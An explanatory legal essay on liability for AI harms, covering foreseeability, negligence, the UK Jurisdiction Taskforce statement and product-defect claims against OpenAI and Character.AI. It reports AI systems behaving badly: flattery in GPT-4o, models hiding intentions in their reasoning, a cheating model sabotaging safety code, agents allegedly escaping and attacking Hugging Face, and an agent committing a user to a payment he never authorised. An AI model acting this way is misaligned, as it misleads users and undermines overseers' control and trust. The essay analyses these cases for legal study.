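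California's lawsuit followed on 16 November. According to Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and that its practices are a public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, also reports the allegation of more than 80 escapes.

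Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Lansing adds that the complaint dismisses the "rogue" agent as a self-serving story that lets OpenAI disclaim responsibility for preventable harm. No court has yet tested these allegations. Under a nuisance claim, the state doesn't have to trace one output to one training decision, but it does have to show a serious effect on the public. OpenAI can reply that the known damage from the July attack fell mostly on one company.

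The case could also raise a new question about section 1714.46. Because OpenAI developed and used the agents, the section would bar it from arguing, in a suit by Hugging Face, that they had caused the harm autonomously. But the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff in Bonta's suit is the people of California. If OpenAI blames the agents, the court may have to decide whether a danger to the public counts as harm to that plaintiff.

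## What must a developer foresee, and what does reasonable care in training require?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented, and California's attorney general called it entirely foreseeable. Both can be right, because foreseeability depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm.

In the melanoma case, the developer would say that nobody could have predicted a network that looks for rulers, while the patient would say that anyone who builds a skin classifier can predict missed cancers. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) points out that AI companies often claim they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code still lets them use such evidence to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so a case can depend on whether the court describes the harm as reliance on rulers or as missed cancers.

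### The particular output or the kind of harm?

English courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen harm of that kind, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and an eight-year-old boy knocked one in. The lamp caused an unforeseeable explosion that burned him severely. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable.

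Courts don't always describe the harm so broadly. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but nobody yet knew that the cover would react in the heat. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash and rejected the claim.

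The melanoma case looks more like *Hughes*. A missed melanoma does the same damage whether the network's error came from a ruler or from poor lighting, and every developer of such a tool knows that it will miss some melanomas.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) details three separate stages at which American courts can ask about foreseeability. The last, proximate cause, concerns whether the injury is linked closely enough to the carelessness for liability to be fair.

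| Stage | Who decides | What must be foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | It varies by state: often the particular injury or risk, in a few states a general range of harm, and in Arizona and Wisconsin nothing at this stage |
| Breach | Jury | A risk of harm, but not the exact injury |
| Proximate cause | Jury | An injury of the same general nature as the risk |

The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi illustrates the rule for breach with two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers. A claim can still fail at the proximate cause stage if the injury came about through an unexpected chain of events.

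Abungu thinks duty is the main obstacle for claimants, because a judge can dismiss a case on that ground before a jury hears it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations, and the agent gives a heart patient such a low priority that the patient dies. In states such as New York, where the judge looks at the particular injury, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated this scheduling error. Abungu wants judges there to consider the general category of harm instead, and accept that autonomous agents can injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended). The jury would then decide whether the developer was careless. The proposal covers only physical and mental injuries, and only agents that carry out tasks with little or no supervision.

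Abungu considers it unfair for developers to escape liability because of unpredictability that they engineered. Developers could build decision trees or other models that people can read, but they prefer large neural networks, which are more accurate. They could also specify more of an agent's behaviour by hand, but instead they set a reward and let training find the strategy.

This is a good answer to a developer who talks about a neural network's behaviour as if it were outside anyone's control, but it doesn't show that choosing the network was careless. The skin network of McGill and colleagues was much more accurate than the best classifier based on the checklist scores, and patients benefit from that accuracy too. Abungu's proposal can withstand this objection because it only keeps the judge from dismissing the patient's claim.

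The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have a different worry about removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that making someone pay for a harm nobody could have foreseen won't lead anyone to take more care. Abungu replies that a jury would still consider foreseeability later, and that developers might respond with general precautions such as making models more transparent. Other scholars reach similar conclusions without reforming duty. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, rejects the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive for tort law and, by Abungu's account, would allow liability where a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

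### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave the most detailed English answer in its legal statement of 7 July 2026, which six lawyers drafted in consultation with a wider group of experts. It deals only with harm that nobody intended. The statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

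The Taskforce defines AI by its autonomy. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that autonomy here means an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user. Every system that fits this definition is therefore unpredictable to some extent, so if unpredictability alone were a defence, nobody would ever be liable for AI.

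The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Much would depend on what the system could do, how autonomous it was, and how closely people supervised it or should have done.

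That wording favours the patient, because it refers to acts of a kind. But Mandagere reports that the Taskforce also thinks a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. These two positions are compatible because they concern different parts of the claim. A missed cancer is the kind of harm that a bad skin classifier causes, so the developer can't call it too remote. The patient must still show what the developer should have done differently, and a developer can't be expected to run a test that they had no reason to think of.

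But a developer can often find a problem without predicting it. Testing the classifier on photographs that patients took at home, most of them without rulers, would have revealed the extra missed cancers even if nobody had thought about rulers. The patient could then argue that any careful developer would test a tool on the kind of photographs it would receive. A developer can therefore be careless without foreseeing the particular output, if an ordinary precaution against foreseeable harm would have caught the failure.

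For a learned system, the Taskforce expects courts to look at the data the developer used to train and test it. The Taskforce also considered whether the system's learning could break the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the Taskforce's draft compared this possibility to a natural disaster that overtakes the defendant's wrongdoing, but predicted that courts would be slow to accept it. In the final version, Mandagere explains, the Taskforce compares AI to a child, whose actions usually don't break the chain even when they are deliberate. The comparison works for causation but understates how much care a developer can take. A developer has more control over what a system learns from than a parent has over what a child learns from, and can test many copies of the system before releasing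 it.

### General-purpose models and opaque ones

The Taskforce treats developers of general-purpose models more leniently than developers of narrow tools. It thinks the developer of a foundation model, a large model that other firms adapt for many purposes, is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A&O Shearman explain that these models have so many possible uses that it may be hard to show any one of them was foreseeable. If a clinic started diagnosing moles with a general chatbot that nobody had tested for this, the clinic would be more likely to be liable than the chatbot's developer.

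This leniency makes less sense when the failure doesn't depend on how the system is used. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its users say will do so about their health, their money and their quarrels. Its developer can foresee trouble without knowing which subject a user will raise.

Deliberate misuse is also different, because another person chooses to do harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) says the Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who isn't normally liable for stabbings. A developer might be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubt that the comparison is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, because a misused AI model could do much more widespread damage than a knife.

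The Taskforce thinks an application developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman find this surprising, because a developer might then avoid liability by doing nothing. But they think the danger is limited, since a developer that withholds updates makes injuries more likely and may be in breach if a court finds a duty anyway.

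The Taskforce thinks the ordinary but-for test will usually work even when an AI is opaque. HSF Kramer report that the draft distinguished two reasons why it might not. The evidence may be missing because somebody destroyed it or never collected it, or it may exist but nobody can work out from it why the AI did what it did. Missing evidence is the easier problem, because judges can draw inferences and experts can run simulations with different inputs or guardrails, as A&O Shearman note. For the second problem, true opacity, the Taskforce looks to the relaxed test from the asbestos cases.

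The Taskforce finds the problems "neither more severe nor different in kind" from those in other fields, as Mishcon de Reya quote it. But it also concedes that "liability gaps" may emerge over proof of causation, according to the Law Gazette. A&O Shearman add that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the law. Pinsent Masons, however, read the statement as making developers more likely to be liable the more a system can do by itself. Both readings have some truth, because greater autonomy gives a developer more reason to supervise a system but also makes it harder to prove which lapse in supervision caused the harm.

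### Foreseeable harm and shared fault

Even if everyone agrees that the harm was foreseeable, the court may still have to decide how to divide the loss. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) gives an example that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

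The firm that built the agent could foresee that it might spend too much, but so could anyone else, including the user who left it negotiating overnight. Yao accepts that looking at failures in general terms helps to establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide fault between several people. To divide it, Yao would look in the interaction log for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Heyneman had authorised the agent to approach people, but the agent never asked him about a major payment. On that view, a developer would bear more of the blame if its agent could commit users to large payments without asking, and a user would bear more if they had switched off a confirmation step.

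English courts can make a similar adjustment when the injured person was partly at fault. Mishcon de Reya report the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages, but Pinsent Masons quote the Taskforce as saying that such fault is never a complete defence.

Yao's method is less useful for behaviour that comes from training. The log in the melanoma case would contain one photograph and one wrong answer. A court could see from it that the classifier had failed, but would have to look for the reasons in the training data and test results. To divide fault between the developer and the firm that adapted its model, the court would need to know what each could have discovered before release.

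### What past failures tell the next developer

The law firm Hogan Lovells and Corporate Compliance Insights observe that claimants can point to widely recognised types of AI risk, such as bias, invented facts and overreliance. This proves little, because everyone knows that AI makes mistakes. A published report of a failure that closely resembles the one in court is better evidence, especially if the report included an affordable way to test for it.

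That sort of evidence has existed for medical images since at least 2020. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, as well as their skin classifiers. The copies of the eye disease system varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. They recommended stress tests, which check a model under conditions that matter in practice but may be missing from ordinary test data. Their work would not have led a developer to check for rulers, but Rieger and colleagues had already discussed rulers and coloured patches in 2019. A developer releasing a skin classifier today would struggle to argue that either problem was unforeseeable.

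**Flattery in GPT-4o.** In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it much too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

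The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while and its published guidelines for the model discouraged flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

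This failure was arguably foreseeable. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, found that people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can encourage flattery. OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call", but a court would ask what was reasonable on the day, without hindsight. The company ran several kinds of tests and reversed the update quickly, but it had no test for a risk that its own staff had discussed. The claimant would also have to show an actual injury. OpenAI mentions mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, and some of the pending ChatGPT lawsuits involve related questions.

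Foreseeability is easier to establish for later developers, because anyone who now trains a chatbot on users' ratings without checking for flattery is ignoring a well-known example. The episode also gives developers a reason to test the combined model, since testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model went on to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to programming. On questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original model. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, according to the summary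 in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Before publishing, the researchers asked others in the field to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the actual results as highly surprising. Their ratings are unusually direct evidence about foreseeability. In early 2025, a firm that had trained a coding assistant on careless code could have expected it to write flawed programs, but could argue with some justification that nobody would have expected it to give dangerous medical advice.

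That excuse weakened later in 2025, when Turner and colleagues got similar behaviour by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. They greatly reduced such effects by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

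These experiments used deliberately bad data or tasks that the researchers knew a model could cheat on, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. But they show developers that a narrow fault in the training data can affect behaviour elsewhere. Testing a medical chatbot only on medical questions is therefore harder to defend than it was in 2024.

Suppose a developer trains a model with a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before answering, too. The model may then discuss fewer shortcuts in its reasoning but take more without mentioning them. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it discussed would think the training had worked.

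The developer could hardly claim today that this result was unforeseeable. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. The developer in this example made an ordinary mistake by applying a setting to the wrong text, and a court could judge it much as it would judge a factory that connected a valve to the wrong pipe. The court would ask whether the developer had a reasonable system for checking its settings, and whether it looked for hidden shortcuts as well as openly discussed ones.

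Repeated incidents can make a failure foreseeable even if nobody fully understands the mechanism. Lawyers have been submitting court cases invented by chatbots since at least 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for doing so. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that one can calculate when a model will switch from sound reasoning to invention. The calculation uses a drastically simplified model with four types of content, to which the researchers assigned the numbers themselves, so it is weak evidence about when a real chatbot will fail. Even without this theory, a firm that sells a legal chatbot can know from past incidents that the chatbot may invent cases.

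Rane (2026) argues that people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, so foreseeability depends on the diligence of the system's creators, who currently have little incentive to look for it. If courts asked only what a developer knew, developers could best limit their liability by running few tests and writing nothing down. Under negligence law, courts avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have found out, but they then need a way to decide how much investigation is enough.

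### How much testing is enough?

American lawyers often approach this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the precaution's burden and the expected loss it would avoid.

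Suppose that an AI product has 10 million users. Without extra testing, it will seriously harm 3 in every million, or 30 people. Testing that costs $2 million would reveal enough problems to cut this to 1 in every million, or 10 people. If each injury costs $500,000, the calculation is:

- expected loss without the test: 30 × $500,000 = $15 million
- expected loss with the test: 10 × $500,000 = $5 million
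- loss avoided: $10 million

The developer could have avoided $10 million of harm with a $2 million test, so leaving it out was careless. The test would have been worth its cost even if it had prevented only four injuries.

The difficulty is that a developer seldom knows these probabilities in advance. The answer depends heavily on how much the test would have helped:

| Reduction in serious harm per million users | Injuries avoided | Loss avoided | Was it careless to omit the $2 million test? |
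|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | $10 million | Yes |
| 0.4 | 4 | $2 million | Exactly balanced |
| 0.1 | 1 | $0.5 million | No |

Two competent experts might give the court different estimates of the reduction, such as 2 per million and 0.1 per million. The formula identifies the number they need to argue about, but it can't establish which estimate is right. If the test would either avoid the full $10 million or achieve nothing, it is worth paying for when the chance of avoiding the loss is above 20%.

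A clean test record may not help much either. If the developer simulates a million users and finds no serious harm, the result is still consistent with a true rate of about 3 per million at the usual 95% confidence level. That is the rate that would injure 30 people. To rule out a rate above 0.4 per million, the developer would need about 7.5 million simulated users without a serious failure, and the simulation would have to resemble real use.

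A developer that doesn't know whether a test is worthwhile may still be at fault if it could have found out cheaply. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the $2 million test would avoid $10 million of harm. Its expected benefit is $1 million, so omitting it seems reasonable. But suppose a $100,000 pilot study would reveal whether the full test was worthwhile. The pilot would have a 10% chance of leading the developer to run the full test and save $8 million after paying for it, so it is worth $800,000 on average. Even if the developer could defend skipping the full test, it should have run the pilot. If it argues that it had no idea how likely the test was to help, it should expect the reply that it could have found out for $100,000.

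The formula also doesn't determine whether a particular victim can recover. In the original example, the test would have prevented 20 of the 30 injuries. If nothing distinguishes the victims, there is a 67% chance that it would have prevented any given victim's injury, which is enough to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. If the test would have cut the rate only from 3 per million to 2, omitting it would still have been careless, because it would have avoided $5 million of harm for $2 million. But each victim's chance would fall to 33%, and without better evidence they may all fail to prove causation.

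Courts don't apply the formula mechanically. American juries hear about the likelihood of harm, its severity and the available precautions, and must weigh them as a reasonable person would. English judges consider similar factors, usually without a calculation. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball injured a woman in the street, but the House of Lords found no negligence because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), however, a ship's engineer should have stopped an oil leak because doing so was easy, even though the risk of fire was small. Keating, whose views Abungu discusses, thinks the law should demand more protection from physical harm than a comparison of costs and benefits would. A court that agreed might require the $2 million test even if the test avoided somewhat less than $2 million of harm.

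### Which standards could define reasonable care?

A developer that defends itself by showing that it did what other developers do may still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Judge Hand's cases, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Abungu applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that the widespread use of opaque models doesn't make them acceptable for every purpose.

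In English law, custom carries more weight for professionals, who are normally not negligent if a responsible body of their profession would have done the same. It is unclear whether this protection would extend to AI developers, who have no licence and no common training. Only a few companies train the largest models, so the "responsible body" might also consist of the defendant and its competitors.

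Published standards are a more independent guide. Mandagere notes that the Taskforce calls industry guidance, such as the material collected by the UK's AI Standards Hub, a "useful yardstick" alongside expert evidence. The best-known general documents are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, both published in 2023. Both mainly describe how an organisation should manage risk. Compliance would help a developer show that it had a sensible process for finding problems, but neither document sets a limit on missed melanomas or includes a requirement to test a classifier on images without rulers.

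Hogan Lovells warn that claimants may use a company's internal policies and public commitments as evidence of the standard it should have met. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. If it later released a model despite similar warnings, a claimant would quote that promise. Companies may respond by promising less, though Hogan Lovells advise them to adopt realistic policies and follow them.

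For agents, Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Roughly, a developer would have to make the agent check its actions against the user's limits, be open about what it doesn't know, confirm important steps as it goes, and keep a log that investigators can use. Such a rule would have helped in Davos. It says less about training, where a court could look instead for checks aimed at failures that researchers have already documented:

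| Documented failure | Public since | A check that a careful developer could run |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate models treat some patients differently | 2020 | Train several copies and compare them on each important group |
| Preference feedback rewards flattery | 2023 | Test the combined model for flattery, with power to stop the release |
| Narrow training on bad examples affects behaviour elsewhere | Early 2025 | Repeat general safety tests after every round of specialised training |
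| Penalties on written reasoning hide misbehaviour | March 2025 | Check what each penalty applies to, and count shortcuts the model doesn't mention |

A court shouldn't treat such a list as complete, because a developer could then pass every test on it and ignore a warning about something new. Not every developer needs every check. A firm that sells a tool for sorting holiday photographs has little reason to train fifty copies of it, but the maker of a cancer tool might have reason to.

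When a developer can't estimate a risk before release, it can still limit how many people are exposed to it. At 3 serious injuries per million users, a first release to 100,000 people would cause 0.3 injuries on average, compared with 30 if all 10 million received it at once. An injury that rare could easily go unseen in so small a trial, but the trial may well reveal more common problems of the same kind. OpenAI recognised the flattery it had missed in testing after two days of ordinary use.

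## Is a learned behaviour a product defect under American law?

A patient who cannot prove that anyone was careless may still win in an American court by proving that the product was defective. How much this helps her depends on the type of defect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's volume on the subject, lists three:

| Type of defect | What the plaintiff must show | Does the seller's care matter? |
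|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departed from its intended design | No, the seller is liable even if it took all possible care |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | Yes, in practice, because the comparison resembles negligence |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without them | Yes, in practice, for the same reason |

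Each state's courts decide how far to follow the Restatement, and some use other tests. Suppose that the patient photographed her mole with an app sold to the public. A prescription device would complicate the example, because the Restatement has a more lenient design rule for such devices. Since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal law has also blocked many state claims over devices that passed the Food and Drug Administration's most thorough review.

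### Did the network depart from its design?

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. The intended design of the skin classifier is less clear, because it could be the developer's aim of detecting melanomas or the dataset and training program. If the aim is the design, every missed melanoma is a departure from it, and the developer is liable for all of them however good the network is. But a network that looks for rulers is exactly what the dataset and program produce, so it has no manufacturing defect if they are the design.

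The question is easier if the weights file was corrupted while the patient's phone was downloading it. Her copy then differs from everyone else's, so it has an ordinary manufacturing defect.

It is harder to decide whether wrong labels create a manufacturing defect. Suppose the guidelines told labellers to copy the laboratory's diagnosis, but four of them labelled a confirmed melanoma "benign". The patient could compare those labels to a bad batch of steel, because they departed from what the design called for. If a court agreed, she would not have to show that anyone was careless. The developer would answer that every copy of the network has the same flaw, which usually points to a design defect. But that isn't conclusive, because a whole batch of goods can depart from its specification. If the labellers had instead followed a bad guideline, such as the six-millimetre rule, the labels would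 match the design and this claim would fail.

A written specification would help the patient. If the developer's release documents required the network to catch 85% of melanomas with or without a ruler in the picture, and it catches 60% without one, a jury can measure the shortfall. A developer could avoid this by not writing a specification, but it would then look careless in a negligence claim.

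Lawyers suing over chatbots have generally not claimed manufacturing defects. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has counts for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, but none for a manufacturing defect. The same is true of the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

### Finding a safer design

Most courts judge designs by some form of the risk-utility test. The jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and, under the Restatement, compares the design with a safer alternative that was feasible at the time of sale. For a learned system, the alternative could be different training data, different feedback, or a safeguard outside the model.

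National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that language models may not fit this test, because no particular piece of programming leads to a particular output. The article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative system chooses one word over another. This obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because the patient doesn't have to explain the network's answer. An expert can compare two networks by their results without understanding how either works.

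Suppose that 100,000 people use the app for one photograph each, and that 1,000 of them have a melanoma. The figures are invented:

| Design | Missed melanomas | Harmless lesions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 200 | 9,900 |
| Same network with a lower cut-off | 150 | 19,800 |
| Network retrained with the rulers cropped out | 150 | 10,890 |

The cut-off is the probability of cancer at which the app tells its user to see a doctor. Lowering the cut-off and retraining the app would each catch 50 more melanomas. For each extra melanoma found, the lower cut-off sends 198 more people with harmless lesions to a doctor, while retraining sends about 20. At $150 an appointment, those visits cost $29,700 with the lower cut-off and roughly $3,000 with retraining. Retraining is therefore the stronger alternative, although a late diagnosis may cost so much that a jury would accept either. The cut-off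 appeals to the patient's lawyer because it is a number that somebody chose, like the border weight of 0.1 in the ABCD program, and an expert can try a lower one on the patient's photograph in seconds.

Under the Restatement, a plaintiff does not have to build a prototype if an expert can show that an alternative design was practical. An engineer can often show this for a saw guard from a drawing, but for a neural network the plaintiff will probably still have to pay for retraining.

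California law is more favourable to the plaintiff. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer already has the data and the code, so it can run this comparison more cheaply than she can. She must still prove causation, and may need retrained copies of the model to do so.

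In some chatbot cases, a safer design may already exist. When users' ratings helped make GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version within days. A plaintiff injured during those days could cite that version as a feasible alternative, and OpenAI could hardly argue it was impractical.

### What would an ordinary user expect?

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The plaintiff does not have to propose another design. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court preferred this test to the Restatement's. In California, plaintiffs can use it as an alternative to the risk-utility test, but only where people know from everyday experience what to expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court gave the example of a car that explodes while idling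 at a stop light.

People don't know from everyday experience whether a skin app should catch 80% or 90% of melanomas, so a Californian judge might not let the jury apply the consumer expectations test to an ordinary missed melanoma. But users would be surprised that the app's answer depends on whether there is a ruler in the photo, especially if the app never asked for one. The patient should therefore base her case on that dependence rather than on the app's overall error rate.

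Advertising can raise users' expectations of a product. In *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026), Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted ChatGPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A developer that promotes its product this way will have difficulty arguing that its users expected frequent mistakes.

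### Warnings about a learned flaw

To succeed on failure to warn, the patient must show that the developer knew of the risk or could reasonably have discovered it. The published research makes this easier to show for the ruler problem. She could not have known from a notice that "AI can make mistakes" when to distrust a result, but she might have seen a doctor if warned that the app was less reliable on photographs taken at home.

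Instructing users to put a ruler in the picture would work badly, because the network treats rulers as a sign of cancer. It would probably catch her melanoma but would also flag many harmless moles. Under the Restatement's commentary, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the developer could reasonably have adopted.

The Restatement also includes a duty to warn after the sale if the risk is substantial and the seller can reach the users. A lawnmower maker may not know who owns the machine ten years later, but an app developer can usually notify every user, so it has little excuse for not warning them once it discovers a flaw.

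### Inferring a defect from the failure

The malfunction doctrine lets a plaintiff prove a defect without identifying it. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the evidence must allow a jury to rule out other explanations. If the brakes of a new car fail on the drive home, the buyer does not have to say which part broke.

A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to software in 2013, in the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated unexpectedly. The plaintiff's experts could not identify the precise software fault behind one driver's crash. The judge, applying Georgia law, still let the case go to trial because a jury could infer a defect from the other evidence. Toyota's software was written by hand, and the same reasoning should help plaintiffs even more with learned behaviour, where there may be no single fault to find.

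The doctrine is of little help to the melanoma patient, because sound classifiers miss melanomas too. Suppose that one classifier in ten has a serious hidden flaw and misses 30% of melanomas, while the rest miss 13.5%, as the network of McGill and colleagues did. If all are used equally often, only about 20% of missed melanomas come from a flawed classifier, so one miss is weak evidence of a defect. The doctrine would apply much better to an app that called a photograph of a kitchen table "malignant".

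### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot can be a defective product concerns Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* before trial. At that stage, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She made no finding that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

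The allegations about training were fairly general. Garcia said that Character.AI's founders had built an earlier language model, LaMDA, at Google, which trained it on human dialogue and stories. Google employees worried that people would read too much meaning into such a model's text, and the company declined to release LaMDA. Garcia also said that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that characters created by users rely mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data.

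Conway held that the app was a product in so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not in so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of design complaints were the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and characters "programmed to employ human mannerisms", such as stuttering and saying "uhm".

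The mannerisms don't quite fit in that list. A programmer can add an age check, but a model can pick up "uhm" from the human dialogue it was trained on without anyone programming it. Conway did not consider whether a person had chosen the mannerisms or training had produced them. Anyone arguing that a learned behaviour is a design defect can therefore cite the ruling, but it contains no reasoning on the point.

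Garcia's claims for negligence and failure to warn also survived. Conway found that, as alleged, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control when they released the app. She dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Google remained in the case partly as the alleged maker of a component, a theory that could matter to any firm that supplies a model for someone else's product. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson strongly disagreed, saying the company had not created, designed or managed the app.

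Commentators have described the ruling in very different ways. The legal news service Mealey's (2025) reported that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech", although Conway had said only that she was not prepared to hold that they were speech "at this stage". The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* suggests a general rule for software. The law firm Winston & Strawn more accurately reads the ruling as treating the app as a product only for defects in its design. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

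No appeal court reviewed the ruling. In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Other courts can follow her reasoning, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

### The ChatGPT cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that twelve California suits against OpenAI be coordinated as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The procedural order paused the cases, including any further argument about whether the complaints stated valid claims, until a coordinating judge took over.

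The order therefore contains no findings about ChatGPT, but the plaintiffs' request for coordination summarises the allegations in eight of the suits. Five concern deaths, including those of two teenagers. All eight concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs say OpenAI deliberately designed the model to make people psychologically dependent on it, through a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy". They also say OpenAI tested the model too little and failed to warn users.

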